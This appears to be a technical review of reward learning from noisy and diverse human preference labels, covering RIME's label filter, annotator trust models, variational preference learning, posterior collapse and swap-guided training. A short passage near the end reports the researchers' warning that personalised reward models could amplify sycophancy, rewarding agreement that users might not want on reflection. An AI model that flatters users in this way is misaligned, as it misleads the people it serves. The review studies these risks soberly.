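| Pairs with wrong labels | Walker, 30% | Walker, 40% | Cheetah, 30% | Cheetah, 40% | Quadruped, 30% | Quadruped, 40% |
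|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any (uniform) | 363 | 120 | 473 | 309 | 313 | 102 |
| Similar, measured directly | 517 | 360 | 381 | 270 | 214 | 89 |
| Similar, in latent space | 663 | 94 | 369 | 212 | 230 | 130 |
| Close calls | 498 | 113 | 182 | 2 | 195 | 120 |
| Uneven force | 625 | 271 | 440 | 114 | 216 | 107 |
| Close and similar, measured directly | 369 | 170 | 295 | 0 | 156 | 91 |
| Close and similar, in latent space | 267 | 84 | 433 | 251 | 150 | 120 |
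| Close, with uneven force | 338 | 90 | 403 | 79 | 130 | 58 |
| Adversarial | 550 | 217 | 408 | 26 | 85 | 79 |

On Cheetah with 30% of labels wrong, RIME scored 473 under uniform noise and 182 when the errors fell on close calls. That difference is about 4.6 standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. PEBBLE, which has no filter, scored 322 with the same kind of errors. When 40% of labels were wrong and the errors fell on pairs that were both close calls and similar, RIME scored 0 and PEBBLE 280.

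A filter can do worse than no filter because its mistakes reinforce one another. Wrong labels on close pairs pass through the filter and shift the learned rewards. Correct labels on other pairs may then have a high loss, so the filter drops or reverses them. Li and colleagues judge how hard errors are to detect by the agent's final return, which also depends on how much harm each undetected error does. Counting the wrong labels the filter caught would separate the difficulty of detection from the harm.

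Errors on similar pairs can be nearly harmless, because similar segments should usually get similar rewards. On Walker at a 40% error rate, RIME scored 360 when the errors fell on directly similar pairs and 120 under uniform noise. The difference is 2.7 standard errors, but the experiments include 96 comparisons with uniform noise, and a few gaps this large would arise by chance. The same ordering held on Walker at 20% and 30% and on Cheetah at 20%, but not at the other error rates on Cheetah or at any error rate on Quadruped.

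Patterned errors did more harm than uniform ones in 65 of the 96 comparisons. The share was 83% at 10% corruption, 46% at 20%, 75% at 30% and 67% at 40%. These counts may slightly overstate the danger of patterned errors, because Li and colleagues tuned the mix of closeness and uneven force separately for each task and corruption rate.

In the robot-arm tasks, the pattern of errors can greatly affect return even when the error rate is fixed. On Button Press with 40% of labels wrong, RIME's return was 1,238 under uniform noise, 2,907 when the errors fell on pairs with uneven movement, and 68 when they fell on close calls.

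Li and colleagues also ran PEBBLE, SURF and RUNE, three methods without a filter. They report that RIME was not consistently the best in 94% of cases on Cheetah, 63% on Walker and 56% on Quadruped. But by our count from the final returns in their tables, at least one of the other methods beat RIME in 81% of cases on Cheetah, 50% on Walker and 28% on Quadruped, so the filter usually helped on Quadruped.

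The rerun also raises a question about how well RIME handles uniform noise, which its developers designed the filter for. They reported 741 on Walker with 30% of labels flipped, but Li and colleagues got 363 with the same 1,000 comparisons, less than PEBBLE's 535. The Quadruped results agree closely (301 and 313), so the second study reproduced RIME's advantage there but not on Walker.

Knowing the pattern makes the problem much easier. On Walker, Li and colleagues gave the algorithm the error rate and the fact that errors fell on similar pairs. It then trained only on the pairs least likely to be wrong, and outperformed ordinary RIME at every error rate. When it wasn't given the rate and discarded the more similar half of the pairs, it still beat RIME at error rates of 30% and 40%. Developers who collect labels from people rarely have this information, although they could estimate it by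 asking some questions twice.

### Vision-language models as annotators

Some developers replace human annotators with vision-language models, which take images and text as input. Li and colleagues had three sizes of Qwen2.5-VL compare images from two simulated tasks, CartPole, where a moving cart has to keep a pole upright, and Soccer, where a robot arm has to push a ball into a goal. For comparison, they also trained agents on an oracle's labels after flipping a random share of them equal to the share the model got wrong.

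| Task and model size (parameters) | Wrong labels | Return with the model's labels | Return with random flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole, 7 billion | 45.8% | −201 | −2,237 |
| CartPole, 32 billion | 7.0% | −158 | −22 |
| CartPole, 72 billion | 0.8% | −46 | −23 |
| Soccer, 7 billion | 46.3% | 5 | 67 |
| Soccer, 32 billion | 35.6% | 301 | 362 |
| Soccer, 72 billion | 29.6% | 85 | 3 |

On CartPole, the agent learned from the smallest model's labels even though they were barely better than guessing, but it failed when labels were flipped at random at the same error rate. At that rate, about 200 labels with random flips carry as much information as one perfect label. The model's errors fell mostly on pairs of images in which the pole leaned at nearly the same angle, so its labels on clearly different images were still useful.

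Li and colleagues conclude that vision-language models make errors that resemble those on similar pairs. The other results support this less well. With the two larger models, which had only one run each, random flips gave better returns on CartPole, and no agent solved Soccer under either kind of noise. Some mistakes also had a different cause. In one Soccer image, the model described the ball as out of view when it was already in the goal. An error like that can reverse the label on an easy and important pair.

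### How a latent constraint should fare

Li and colleagues didn't test Xue and colleagues' method, but the way the constraint works suggests different results for each pattern.

Latent-space regularisation should work best when the errors fall on pairs of similar segments. To fit a wrong label on two nearly identical segments, the encoder would have to move their latent vectors apart, which increases the penalty. Fitting the correct labels on other pairs does not require this. The two segments therefore keep similar scores, and the wrong label has little effect.

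This argument depends on how the encoder measures similarity. A variational autoencoder keeps whatever helps to reconstruct the behaviour, which may not include what matters for the reward. Two segments could be close in its latent space even though the robot loses its balance at the end of only one. A reward model's encoder has to separate them, so the constraint protects less against a wrong label on that pair.

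The effect of errors on close pairs is harder to predict. The constraint removes small reward differences first, so reversed labels on these pairs should erase some fine detail but leave the large differences intact. The agent might learn to run well, though not as well as it could. However, the simulated errors depend on the learned reward. If the constraint blurs the scores early in training, more pairs with large true differences will look close, and their labels will flip too.

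Errors linked to force are likely to be the worst case. Running fast takes force, so when two segments have very different torques, the true reward will usually favour the more forceful one. Flipping those labels teaches the reward model to prefer gentle, slow movement when the difference in force is large. The constraint removes consistent patterns like this one last. RIME did fairly well with these errors on Walker, scoring 625 at 30% compared with 363 under uniform noise, so the two methods may have different weaknesses.

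RIME's code is public and already includes the tasks, so adding an encoder and a KL term would take a modest amount of work. Running the modified code at several values of φ with each type of noise would test all these predictions.

### Labels from a hundred people

Uni-RLHF, published in 2024, is an annotation platform with public datasets of human comparisons. Yuan and colleagues used its labels, which came from a hundred crowdworkers, for simulated robots that run, walk, hop or find their way through a maze. A training set of 2,000 comparisons averages 20 labels per person, which is too few to learn much about any one person's preferences.

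These datasets support offline training, in which the policy learns only from recorded behaviour. As with InfoRM's fixed dataset, the annotators therefore can't correct new mistakes as the policy changes.

Nobody knows the error rate of the Uni-RLHF labels, because measuring it would require knowing what each person was trying to reward. Researchers instead score the trained agents by the official reward. Yuan and colleagues report that on one of the walking datasets, agents trained on people's labels scored higher than an agent trained on the official reward. The labels evidently contained useful information, however often they disagreed with that reward.

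Some methods that learn efficiently from simulated labels have also failed on crowd labels. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (Zhou and Biyik, 2026) represents uncertainty about a reward model as a Gaussian distribution over its weights. A network has too many weights for this to be practical, so the method restricts the distribution to 200 directions in weight space. After each new label, it updates the distribution with an extended Kalman filter, a standard method for tracking a changing quantity from noisy measurements. It then selects the question whose answer should be most informative.

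This method predicted held-out labels at least about as well as four other Bayesian methods, with only 60 questions per task and roughly 5–15% of the simulated labels wrong. In one set of tests, its average log-likelihood was around −0.25. Guessing gives −0.69, and a perfect prediction gives 0. But when Zhou and Biyik used labels from human crowds, none of the five methods predicted them well.

They attribute this to annotators with different preferences, which a distribution with a single peak can't represent. The explanation is plausible but incomplete. An ensemble, one of the other methods, also did poorly, although it can settle on several different reward functions. Even a distribution with many peaks would still express uncertainty about which single reward function is right. To represent a population with several reward functions, the model has to allow different labels to come from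 different ones.

Random error could produce the same result. If 40% of labels were wrong at random, even a model with the true reward function would have an average log-likelihood of only −0.67. A poor score on crowd labels is therefore not enough to tell whether people disagreed or made mistakes, which is the identification problem again.

Zhou and Biyik warn that working in a reduced subspace of the network's weights might neglect minority preferences. A latent bottleneck poses a similar risk, although it restricts the network's representation of the input instead.

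### Experts chosen by behaviour

PrefMoE, Yuan and colleagues' combination of several reward models, begins with two shared networks that process the states and actions of a whole segment. Four reward models, called experts, then each score the segment in their own way, and a small network called the router decides how much each score counts:

$$R(\sigma) = \sum_{k=1}^{4} g_k(\sigma)\, R_k(\sigma)$$

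Here $R_k(\sigma)$ is expert k's total reward for segment σ, and the weights $g_k(\sigma)$ are positive and add up to 1. One expert might specialise in steady movement and another in forward progress. Another loss term penalises unequal use of the experts over a batch of segments. Without it, the router came to rely on a single expert within 1,000 passes through the data.

The table shows results averaged over five runs. The first two rows use Uni-RLHF's crowd labels and report scores where 100 is expert level. The last row uses labels from ten annotators and reports success rates.

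| Tasks | Model that scores single steps | Similar model with RIME's filter | Whole segments, one expert | Whole segments, four experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running, walking, hopping | 60.7 | 67.3 | 77.4 | 83.5 |
| Mazes | 25.6 | 30.8 | 48.6 | 55.0 |
| Robot arm | 62.7% | 62.5% | 73.4% | 74.6% |

The paper reports an average of 84.3 for four experts on the running, walking and hopping tasks, but its individual results average 83.5. Most of the improvement comes from scoring whole segments, which adds 16.7 points in the first row, while the extra experts add 6.1. RIME's filter helped in the first two rows but not on the robot-arm tasks. Yuan and colleagues suggest that on those tasks the filter removed answers to difficult questions rather than errors.

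They also flipped some of the human labels at random. PrefMoE lost about 3.4 points for each additional 10% of labels flipped, compared with 6.8 for the single expert and 2.5 for the model with RIME's filter. With 20% or more flipped, the filtered model did better than the single expert (59.8 against 57.0 at 30%), but both remained well behind PrefMoE.

Another test varied the number of annotators from 10 to 100 while keeping the total number of comparisons fixed. With ten annotators, one expert did almost as well as four, but with a hundred it did much worse, which Yuan and colleagues take as evidence that the router handles diversity. The size of the effect is surprising, because two labels drawn at random come from different people 90% of the time with ten equally active annotators and 99% with a hundred, so the smaller group should already contain most of the conflict. If the hundred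 people shared 2,000 comparisons, ten of them would have supplied only about 200, and the paper doesn't explain where the rest of the ten-annotator data came from.

Yuan and colleagues' explanations don't always match their results. For the medium-sized maze, they explain why one expert does better than four, but their table shows four experts scoring higher, 65.1 to 60.4.

The larger problem is that the router's input is the behaviour, with no information about the annotator. If two people disagree about the same pair of segments, PrefMoE predicts the same preference for both. Its reward is still a single function of the segment, trained with the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss. With unlimited labels and a flexible enough network, it would rank segments by their Borda count, as one flexible reward model would. Its advantage must therefore come from fitting limited data better, not from representing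 people who want different things.

The extra experts also make the network larger. Comparing PrefMoE with a single expert with the same total number of parameters would show how much of the gain depends on routing.

### Trust in each annotator

TriTrust, Hosseini and colleagues' version of PEBBLE with a trust value for each annotator, does use identities. If annotator k has the trust value $\alpha_k$, the predicted probability that this person prefers the first of two segments is

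$$P_k = \frac{1}{1+\exp(-\alpha_k\, \Delta R)}$$

where ΔR is the first segment's total reward minus the second's. This is B-Pref's rationality β with a separate value for each person, except that it can be negative. With a reward gap of 2, an annotator with trust 1 picks the better segment 88% of the time, one with trust 0 guesses, and one with trust −1 picks it only 12% of the time.

The method learns the trust values and the reward model together from the same labels. Reversing the sign of every trust value and every reward leaves all the predictions unchanged, so the labels alone can't determine whether the reward has the correct sign. The method has to start by assuming that most annotators are reliable, so it fails when reversed annotators outnumber reliable ones.

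The unreliable annotators in Hosseini and colleagues' simulations were either random or consistently wrong, but real annotators rarely disagree with the majority about everything. Suppose someone agrees with the others on the 30% of comparisons that involve safety but prefers slower movement in the remaining 70%, where the others prefer faster movement. If the reward gaps are about equal in size, that person's best-fitting trust value is negative. TriTrust would then reverse all their labels, including the safety labels that everyone agreed on.

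## A latent variable for each annotator

Someone may agree with other people about safety but not about speed. Representing this takes a vector rather than a single trust value, because a vector can encode several preferences. Variational preference learning (VPL) infers such a vector from a few of a person's labels and gives it to the reward model as input, so the same behaviour can get a different score for each person.

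### Inferring a person from a few labels

Poddar, Wan and colleagues introduced the method in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*. The encoder reads a set $D_h$ of comparisons that one person, h, has labelled, and outputs a Gaussian distribution over a latent vector z. The decoder reads z together with a behaviour s and outputs the reward r(s, z). Training minimises

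$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_h\Big[-\mathbb{E}_{z \sim q(z\mid D_h)} \ln P(y \mid s_A, s_B, z) + \phi\,\mathrm{KL}\big(q(z\mid D_h)\,\|\,p(z)\big)\Big]$$

Here P is the Bradley–Terry probability of the person's label y, calculated from r(s_A, z) and r(s_B, z). q is the encoder's Gaussian, and p(z) is the reference distribution, which starts as a standard Gaussian. In the simulated control tasks, training also adjusted the mean and spread of p(z), which made learning more stable.

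A new user answers a few questions, the encoder turns the answers into a vector, and the reward model needs no further training. The method doesn't use names or demographic details, but the dataset has to record which labels came from the same person.

One label is rarely enough, because a question that everyone answers alike reveals nothing about the person. If people disagree on one comparison in six, four random questions have a 52% chance of including a disputed one, and eight have a 77% chance. Poddar and colleagues also used an algorithm to pick the questions expected to be most informative. In the control tasks, this gave the same performance with half as many questions.

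### Describing the behaviour or describing the judge

VPL penalises its latent space with the same KL term as Xue and colleagues' method and InfoRM, but its latent vector describes the annotator rather than the behaviour being judged.

| | Xue and colleagues, InfoRM | VPL |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder's input | One step of behaviour, or one answer | Several labelled comparisons from one person |
| What the KL term limits | Information about the behaviour | Information about the person |
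| What a strong penalty merges | Different behaviours | Different people |
| Result of complete collapse | A constant reward | One reward function for everyone |
| Labels grouped by person | Not needed | Needed |

In both cases the KL term limits how much information the latent vector can hold about the encoder's input. In VPL that input is a person's answers, so the latent vector leaves out information that distinguishes one person from another unless that information improves the predictions enough to outweigh the KL penalty.

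Complete collapse is easy to notice when the latent vector describes behaviour, because an agent can't learn from a constant reward. When the latent vector describes a person, collapse leaves an ordinary reward model fitted to everyone's pooled labels. That model still predicts most comparisons, so its developers may not realise it has stopped distinguishing between people.

Neither penalty can replace the other. VPL's decoder receives the behaviour in full, so it can still memorise wrong labels or learn to favour long answers. A reward model could include both latent vectors, with a separate penalty strength for each.

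### Putting everyone's rewards on one scale

Labels don't fix the scale of a reward, so the model may learn large differences in reward for someone whose answers never conflict and small ones for someone less consistent. VPL trains one policy on everybody's rewards, with z as an extra input, so the people whose rewards have the largest scale would influence training most.

Poddar and colleagues solve this by replacing the raw reward with the average probability that the person prefers a state to other states:

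$$\tilde r(s, z) = \mathbb{E}_{s'}\big[P(s \succ s' \mid z)\big]$$

The average covers 1,000 states sampled from recorded behaviour. For each person, the result lies between 0 and 1 and is in effect that person's Borda count.

For example, suppose one user's raw rewards for three states are 0, 2 and 4, and another's are ten times larger, at 0, 20 and 40. After the conversion, the first user's rewards are 0.07, 0.5 and 0.93, and the second's are 0, 0.5 and 1. The conversion preserves each user's ranking of the states, but once a user's choices are nearly certain, stronger preferences barely change the converted rewards.

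In a maze task, this conversion led to higher success rates than the alternatives. Dividing by each user's average reward failed badly, probably because the zero point is arbitrary and the average can be close to zero. Dividing by the largest reward worked reasonably well.

### Results with simulated users

In the maze, each simulated user wanted the agent to reach one of two goals. An ordinary reward model averaged their preferences, and its agent settled on a wrong goal. VPL's agent succeeded about as often as one that was given each user's true goal. VPL also outperformed the ordinary model when there were ten goals, and in a household task where 100 simulated users ranked five places to put a bowl.

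Poddar and colleagues built two datasets for language models. In Pets, two types of user agree that birds are the best pets and rabbits the worst, but disagree about cats and dogs. UF-P uses UltraFeedback, whose answers have separate scores for several qualities, and each simulated user judges by only one of them. UF-P-2 has one type of user who cares about helpfulness and another who cares about honesty. UF-P-4 adds a type who cares about instruction-following and one who cares about truthfulness.

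The table shows how often each reward model predicted the user's choice. All figures are for GPT-2 except in the last row.

| Dataset | Ordinary reward model | Distributional preference learning | VPL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pets, disputed pairs only | 63.3% | 70.6% | 100% |
| Pets, all pairs | 94.9% | 95.0% | 100% |
| UF-P-2 | 49.8% | 49.6% | 74.8% |
| UF-P-4 | 53.5% | 52.9% | 61.5% |
| UF-P-2, Llama2-7B | 47.2% | 49.5% | 76.4% |

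The ordinary model scored 94.9% on all pairs even though it did little better than guessing about cats and dogs, because it predicted the comparisons on which everyone agrees.

VPL's result on UF-P-2 is less dramatic than it looks. Poddar and colleagues removed every pair on which the two types of user agreed, so no single reward function could score above 50% across both. They also drew the questions used to infer a user's type from a fixed set of 100 pairs, or 16 for Llama2-7B. Since the types disagree on every pair, one correctly labelled pair is enough to identify a user's type. In a separate test with only one type of user, VPL and an ordinary reward model both scored about 77%. VPL's 75–76% on UF-P-2 therefore suggests that it identified the types almost perfectly and that the remaining errors came from judging the answers.

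Wrong answers make it harder to identify a user's type. VPL still beat the other methods when 25% of a test user's answers were flipped, and longer sets of answers made it more robust. If two types of user disagree on every question and each answer has a 25% chance of being flipped, a majority vote misidentifies the user's type 16% of the time after three answers and 5% after nine (our calculation). When half the answers were flipped, they carried no information, and VPL did no better than the ordinary model.

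These language results provide little evidence about the effect of the KL penalty. The penalty's strength was 0.0001 for Pets and zero for UF-P, the harder dataset, so VPL did not regularise its latent space on UF-P.

### Posterior collapse in preference learning

Kim and Kim (2026) found in *Swap-Guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that VPL often loses information about the user. On Pets, a plot of the latent vectors showed two separate clusters, one for each type of user. On UF-P-2 and UF-P-4, the types merged into a single cluster and the model became an ordinary reward model.

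Collapse was measured by counting active units, the latent dimensions whose mean varies noticeably between users. On UF-P-4, VPL had no active units at any constraint strength tested, with either of two Llama 3 models. Its accuracy was about 57%, the same as an ordinary reward model's.

On UF-P-2, the amount of collapse depended on the constraint strength, but the accuracy hardly did.

| Constraint strength φ | 3B model, active units | 3B model, accuracy | 8B model, active units | 8B model, accuracy |
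|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0000003 | 0% | 62.0% | 0% | 62.5% |
| 0.000003 | 88% | 62.4% | 91% | 62.7% |
| 0.00003 | 14% | 62.3% | 91% | 62.5% |
| Ordinary reward model | – | 62.3% | – | 62.6% |

Even with 90% of its latent dimensions active, VPL predicted users' choices no better than a model without a latent variable. The dimensions varied between users, but evidently not in a way that helped the decoder. Preventing collapse is therefore necessary for personalisation but not sufficient.

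The ordinary model scores 62% on this version of UF-P-2 but scored about 50% on the one in the VPL paper, so the two datasets differ. The newer version is much larger and probably keeps pairs on which the two types agree. The collapse is a limitation of VPL, but it doesn't contradict the original result.

### The swap test

Kim and Kim devised a simple check for collapse. They reverse every label in one user's comparisons and run the encoder on both the original and the reversed version. The reversed labels represent a fictitious person who always disagrees with the real one, so an encoder that has learned anything about preferences should produce different latent distributions for the two.

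On Pets with the 3B model, the latent mean changed sign in every dimension, approximately, while the spread stayed the same. The encoder had placed the two opposite users on either side of zero. With the 8B model, neither the mean nor the spread changed, so the encoder was ignoring the labels. (The 8B model's accuracy on Pets was nevertheless 75%, against 61% for an ordinary reward model, so some information about users must have reached the decoder in the runs behind that figure.)

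The test doesn't require knowing the user types, so developers could run it on real data. It shows whether the encoder responds to labels, but not whether this improves the predictions.

Exact sign reversal is also a less natural requirement for real people than for the simulated cat and dog lovers. In Pets, the encoder infers a user only from comparisons of cats with dogs, so reversing one type's answers produces the other type. Reversing a real person's labels produces someone who also prefers insults to courtesy and wrong answers to right ones. Such a user may not exist, and an encoder can be useful without placing them exactly opposite the real person.

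### Swap-guided preference learning

Kim and Kim built the mirror pattern into training. Their method, swap-guided preference learning (SPL), adds three components to VPL.

**A guidance loss.** For each user, the encoder processes the original and the reversed labels, giving means μ and μ′ and log-variances ℓ and ℓ′. A small extra loss rewards opposite means and matching spreads:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{guide}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(1+\cos(\mu,\mu')\big) + \tfrac{\eta}{2}\big(1-\cos(\ell,\ell')\big)$$

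It is zero when μ and μ′ point in exactly opposite directions and ℓ and ℓ′ point in the same direction. The factor η was 0.1.

A single Gaussian can't represent uncertainty about which of two distant groups a user belongs to. SPL therefore passes z through two further transformations, each of which rescales and shifts it. The encoder also outputs a context vector c for the original labels and c′ for the reversed ones. The shift depends on (c − c′)/2, which changes sign when the labels are reversed, and the scale depends on (c + c′)/2, which doesn't change. Kim and Kim call this a preferential inverse autoregressive flow.

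**Adaptive conditioning.** VPL appends z, the user's latent vector, to the vector that represents an answer. SPL instead uses z to rescale and shift the answer's vector, so the decoder can give z more influence when z is informative.

SPL showed no collapse at any of the three constraint strengths. The table compares the methods at φ = 0.000003.

| Dataset and model | Ordinary reward model | VPL | SPL |
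|---|---|---|---|
| Pets, 3B | 57.5% | 99.7% | 100% |
| Pets, 8B | 60.7% | 75.3% | 100% |
| UF-P-2, 3B | 62.3% | 62.4% | 63.3% |
| UF-P-2, 8B | 62.6% | 62.7% | 63.7% |
| UF-P-4, 3B | 57.1% | 57.0% | 61.6% |
| UF-P-4, 8B | 57.4% | 57.1% | 62.2% |

The gain of four to five points on UF-P-4 is large compared with the variation across three runs, which was a few tenths of a point. On UF-P-2 the gain is only about one point. SPL adds less than 2% to the training time.

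The flexible distribution matters most. On UF-P-4 with the 8B model, it raised accuracy to 59.1% on its own and to about 62.1% with either of the other two components. The guidance loss alone left accuracy at 57.2% with no active units, perhaps partly because the cosine depends only on direction, so two vectors of almost zero length can satisfy the loss perfectly. Removing the guidance loss from the full set of three components lowered accuracy by 0.1 points on the 8B model but by 3 points on the 3B model.

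On noisy data, with a quarter of the labels flipped, adaptive conditioning raised SPL's score with the 3B model from 58.1% to 61.4%.

### What causes the collapse

The KL penalty in these experiments was probably too small to cause the collapse, even though a collapsed encoder avoids it entirely by matching the reference distribution exactly. Distinguishing four equally common types takes ln 4, or about 1.4 nats. At φ = 0.00003, the largest KL weight that Kim and Kim tried, this would add 0.00004 to the loss. Raising accuracy from 57% to 62% lowers the preference loss by about 0.02 if the model is equally confident about every pair, which is hundreds of times the added penalty (our arithmetic).

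A collapsed model is therefore far from the minimum of its loss. On UF-P-2, the smallest KL weight produced complete collapse and a weight ten times larger didn't, so collapse doesn't simply increase with the weight. The penalty probably completes the collapse rather than starting it. Once the decoder ignores z, the preference loss no longer affects the encoder, and even a tiny penalty can move the encoder's output to the reference distribution.

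A strong decoder is a better explanation for how the process starts. Early in training, z is mostly noise, while the text of an answer already predicts many labels. The decoder learns the shared preferences from the text and learns to ignore z. The difference between the two versions of UF-P-2 fits this explanation. In the original version, the types disagree on every pair, so the decoder can't reduce its loss without information about the user. In Kim and Kim's version, it can reach 62% accuracy without that information. The collapse on Pets with the larger language model also fits.

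Koo, Kim and colleagues (2026) found related evidence in *Federated Variational Preference Alignment with Gumbel-Softmax Prior for Personalized User Preferences*. Their method, FedVPA-GP, uses the latent vector to adjust a frozen language model's initial preference. They report that in one of their two models, Qwen-2 0.5B, this preference was so strong that the latent vector received little training signal. They therefore removed the frozen model's preference at random in half of the training steps, so that the prediction in those steps had to come from the latent vector.

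The evidence that sparse data contributes to the collapse is mixed. Kim and Kim name it as a cause, but when they gave VPL only two to four comparisons per user on UF-P-4, its active units rose from 0% to 31%. Its accuracy stayed at the level of an ordinary reward model. Fewer labels make users harder to recognise, but they didn't make the collapse worse in this experiment.

Koo and colleagues attribute the problem more directly to scarce data. They study federated learning, where each person's device trains on its own labels and shares only model updates and summary statistics. If the preference loss is summed over a person's n labels but the KL term is counted only once, the KL penalty is relatively stronger when n is small. Their method, FedVPA-GP, replaces the standard Gaussian prior with a weighted mixture of other people's latent distributions, which gives each device a more informative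 prior. Another loss pulls each person's latent vector towards one of two orthogonal prototypes.

The FedVPA-GP experiments used simulated clients, each with only helpfulness comparisons or only harmlessness comparisons, and compared the method with FedVPL, a plain federated version of VPL. GPT-4o judged how often the resulting policies beat a baseline. With more clients, each one has fewer labels.

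| Language model and measure | FedVPL, 10 clients | FedVPL, 100 clients | FedVPA-GP, 10 clients | FedVPA-GP, 100 clients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2 0.5B, helpful | 62.2% | 53.1% | 66.5% | 55.2% |
| Qwen-2 0.5B, harmless | 84.6% | 77.3% | 89.2% | 82.3% |
| Gemma-2B, helpful | 66.8% | 53.3% | 73.2% | 60.2% |
| Gemma-2B, harmless | 89.2% | 80.4% | 96.3% | 92.5% |

FedVPA-GP scored highest in every comparison, but when the number of clients increased, its score fell clearly less than FedVPL's only on harmlessness with Gemma-2B. The scores of federated methods without a latent variable also fell, by 6 to 11 points. Data scarcity hurts all of these methods, so the declines aren't good evidence of posterior collapse in particular.

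FedVPA-GP generalised better than FedVPL to people who took no part in training. Its win rate on helpfulness fell from 65.3% to 63.2% for these new clients, while FedVPL's fell from 56.2% to 49.3%.

The method's adjustment for each person depends on the latent vector but not on the two answers. If a person's vector is fixed, the adjustment adds the same amount to the score for choosing the first answer in every comparison, so it can't express a preference for helpfulness or harmlessness. During training, the encoder computes a new vector from each labelled pair, so the reported gains may depend on something other than a stable description of the person.

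### Real users

All the users so far in this comparison of latent-variable methods were simulated. *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues, 2025) tested VPL on comparisons from real people. The researchers selected 131 users of Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare anonymous chatbots, and 723 participants in PRISM, an international study of people's preferences about chatbots. They kept only users with at least five comparisons, only prompts that seemed open to personal taste, and only pairs on which five model judges disagreed strongly.

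The table gives accuracy on new comparisons by the test users. PAL represents each user as a mixture of a few shared prototypes, and GPO learns to predict preferences from a user's earlier choices.

| Reward model | Chatbot Arena, 3B | Chatbot Arena, 8B | PRISM, 3B | PRISM, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VPL | 56.7% | 54.9% | 58.3% | 58.2% |
| PAL | 60.6% | 56.7% | 56.8% | 54.2% |
| GPO | 53.9% | 56.7% | 55.3% | 56.5% |
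| Ordinary, no personal information | 69.0% | 68.3% | 61.7% | 64.3% |

An ordinary reward model beat VPL by 12 to 13 points on Chatbot Arena and by 3 to 6 points on PRISM. On Chatbot Arena, the 95% margin of error for VPL is almost 6 points, so the 8B result could be due to chance.

The comparison isn't fair to the personal models, though, because Ryan and colleagues trained the ordinary model on the unfiltered datasets, with about 23,000 comparisons from Chatbot Arena and 44,000 from PRISM. The filtered Chatbot Arena data contain only 23 training users, who made perhaps 200 comparisons in total. No method could learn much from 23 people about how tastes vary. The published table doesn't include a fair test, which would give VPL and the ordinary model the same comparisons. The results do show that a large amount of other people's data can be more useful than a little personal data.

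Ryan and colleagues' own method, SynthesizeMe, replaces the latent vector with text. A language model proposes reasons for a user's past choices, tests whether they help predict the user's other choices, and writes a short description of the user. Adding these descriptions to the ordinary reward model changed its accuracy by about 1 point or less, within the margin of error. The descriptions helped more when a language model acted as the judge without training on the dataset. With the 8B model, accuracy on Chatbot Arena rose from 53.7% to 61.6% when the prompt included the description and examples of the user's choices.

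A description has the advantage that people can read and correct it. Ryan and colleagues checked the descriptions against PRISM participants' own statements of what they wanted from a chatbot. According to GPT-4o-mini's ratings, 56% of the descriptions from a 70-billion-parameter model matched the right person's statement, but about 46% matched a random person's. So most of what these descriptions contain would suit many users.

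Real people's answers are also noisier than the simulated users' answers. In the 2026 memory study, people repeated only 68% of their own choices after three days. Pairs on which model judges disagree are likely to include many close calls, so many of a person's labels would be unpredictable even with a perfect description of that person.

Neither Kim and Kim nor Koo and colleagues tested with real people, so it is unknown whether preventing collapse would close any of the gap on Chatbot Arena or PRISM.

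### Treating a person's errors as their values

VPL assumes that consistent differences between people reflect what they want. Poddar and colleagues say they are less concerned with irrationality than with preferences that differ for good reason. But a short-sighted annotator who always overlooks stumbles at the start of a clip is as consistent as one who doesn't mind stumbling. The encoder can give both annotators the same vector, in which case the robot will stumble for both.

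Pooling can be better in such cases. Suppose five people share one standard, and each overlooks a different one of five faults. Four of the five then mark down each fault, so a pooled reward model penalises all five faults, each by ln 4, or about 1.39. A perfectly fitted personal model would give each person a robot with the fault they overlook. The KL penalty does little to prevent this, because modelling a consistent error improves the predictions as much as modelling a consistent preference.

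With chatbots, the user may enjoy the error. Ryan and colleagues warn that personalisation could amplify sycophancy, and Koo and colleagues warn of filter bubbles that reinforce harmful biases. A user who rewards agreement will get more of it, even if they would not want that on reflection.

The best reply is that pooling doesn't solve the problem either. It corrects errors only when most people don't share them, and it overrules sincere minorities in the same way. A personal model at least preserves the difference so that someone can examine it. Developers could show the short-sighted annotator the start of the clip again and ask whether the stumble matters. If the answer changes, the original label was an error; otherwise, the robot should probably respect the annotator's preference.

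VPL also limits how much an occasional labelling mistake can distort a reward function. The decoder learns reward functions from many people, and a user's few labels select among them. One careless answer may therefore place a user in the wrong group, but it is unlikely to produce a reward function that matches nobody's preferences. This protection fails when mistakes are common, because they then form groups of their own.

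The reply is convincing for matters of taste, such as where someone keeps their bowls, but weaker where an answer can be factually wrong or harm other people. For these cases, Poddar and colleagues suggest that designers could list topics on which the system doesn't personalise. They also suggest using the latent distribution to spot rare users, but unusual but sincere people would be just as rare as malicious ones.

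### When one policy has to serve everyone

VPL's policy takes the user's vector as an input, so it can behave differently for different people. This isn't possible when a robot lays one table for a whole family, or when a company publishes a single set of default answers for users it knows nothing about. In such cases, someone has to decide how to combine the personal rewards. Poddar and colleagues state that VPL doesn't aim to reconcile diverse preferences, and they point to social choice theory, the study of collective decisions, for ways to do it.

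The earlier election example shows how much the choice matters. In it, 55% of the annotators rank three options A, B, C and 45% rank them B, C, A. With VPL's rescaled rewards, each group gives its first-, second- and third-ranked options rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0.

| Rule | A | B | C | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of rescaled rewards | 0.55 | 0.725 | 0.225 | B |
| Lowest reward in any group | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | B |
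| Head-to-head majority | Beats both | Beats C | Beats neither | A |

The averages are the same as the pooled Borda counts because each rescaled reward is one person's Borda count. If everyone counts equally and every pair comes up equally often, averaging the personal rewards gives the same ranking as an ordinary reward model fitted to the pooled labels.

Averaging the raw rewards is no safer. If the larger group's rewards happen to be 20, 10 and 0 and the smaller group's are 2, 1 and 0, A wins by 11 to 6.4. If the two scales are reversed, B wins by 9.55 to 1.1. The labels don't determine these scales, so the winner could depend on which scales training happens to produce.

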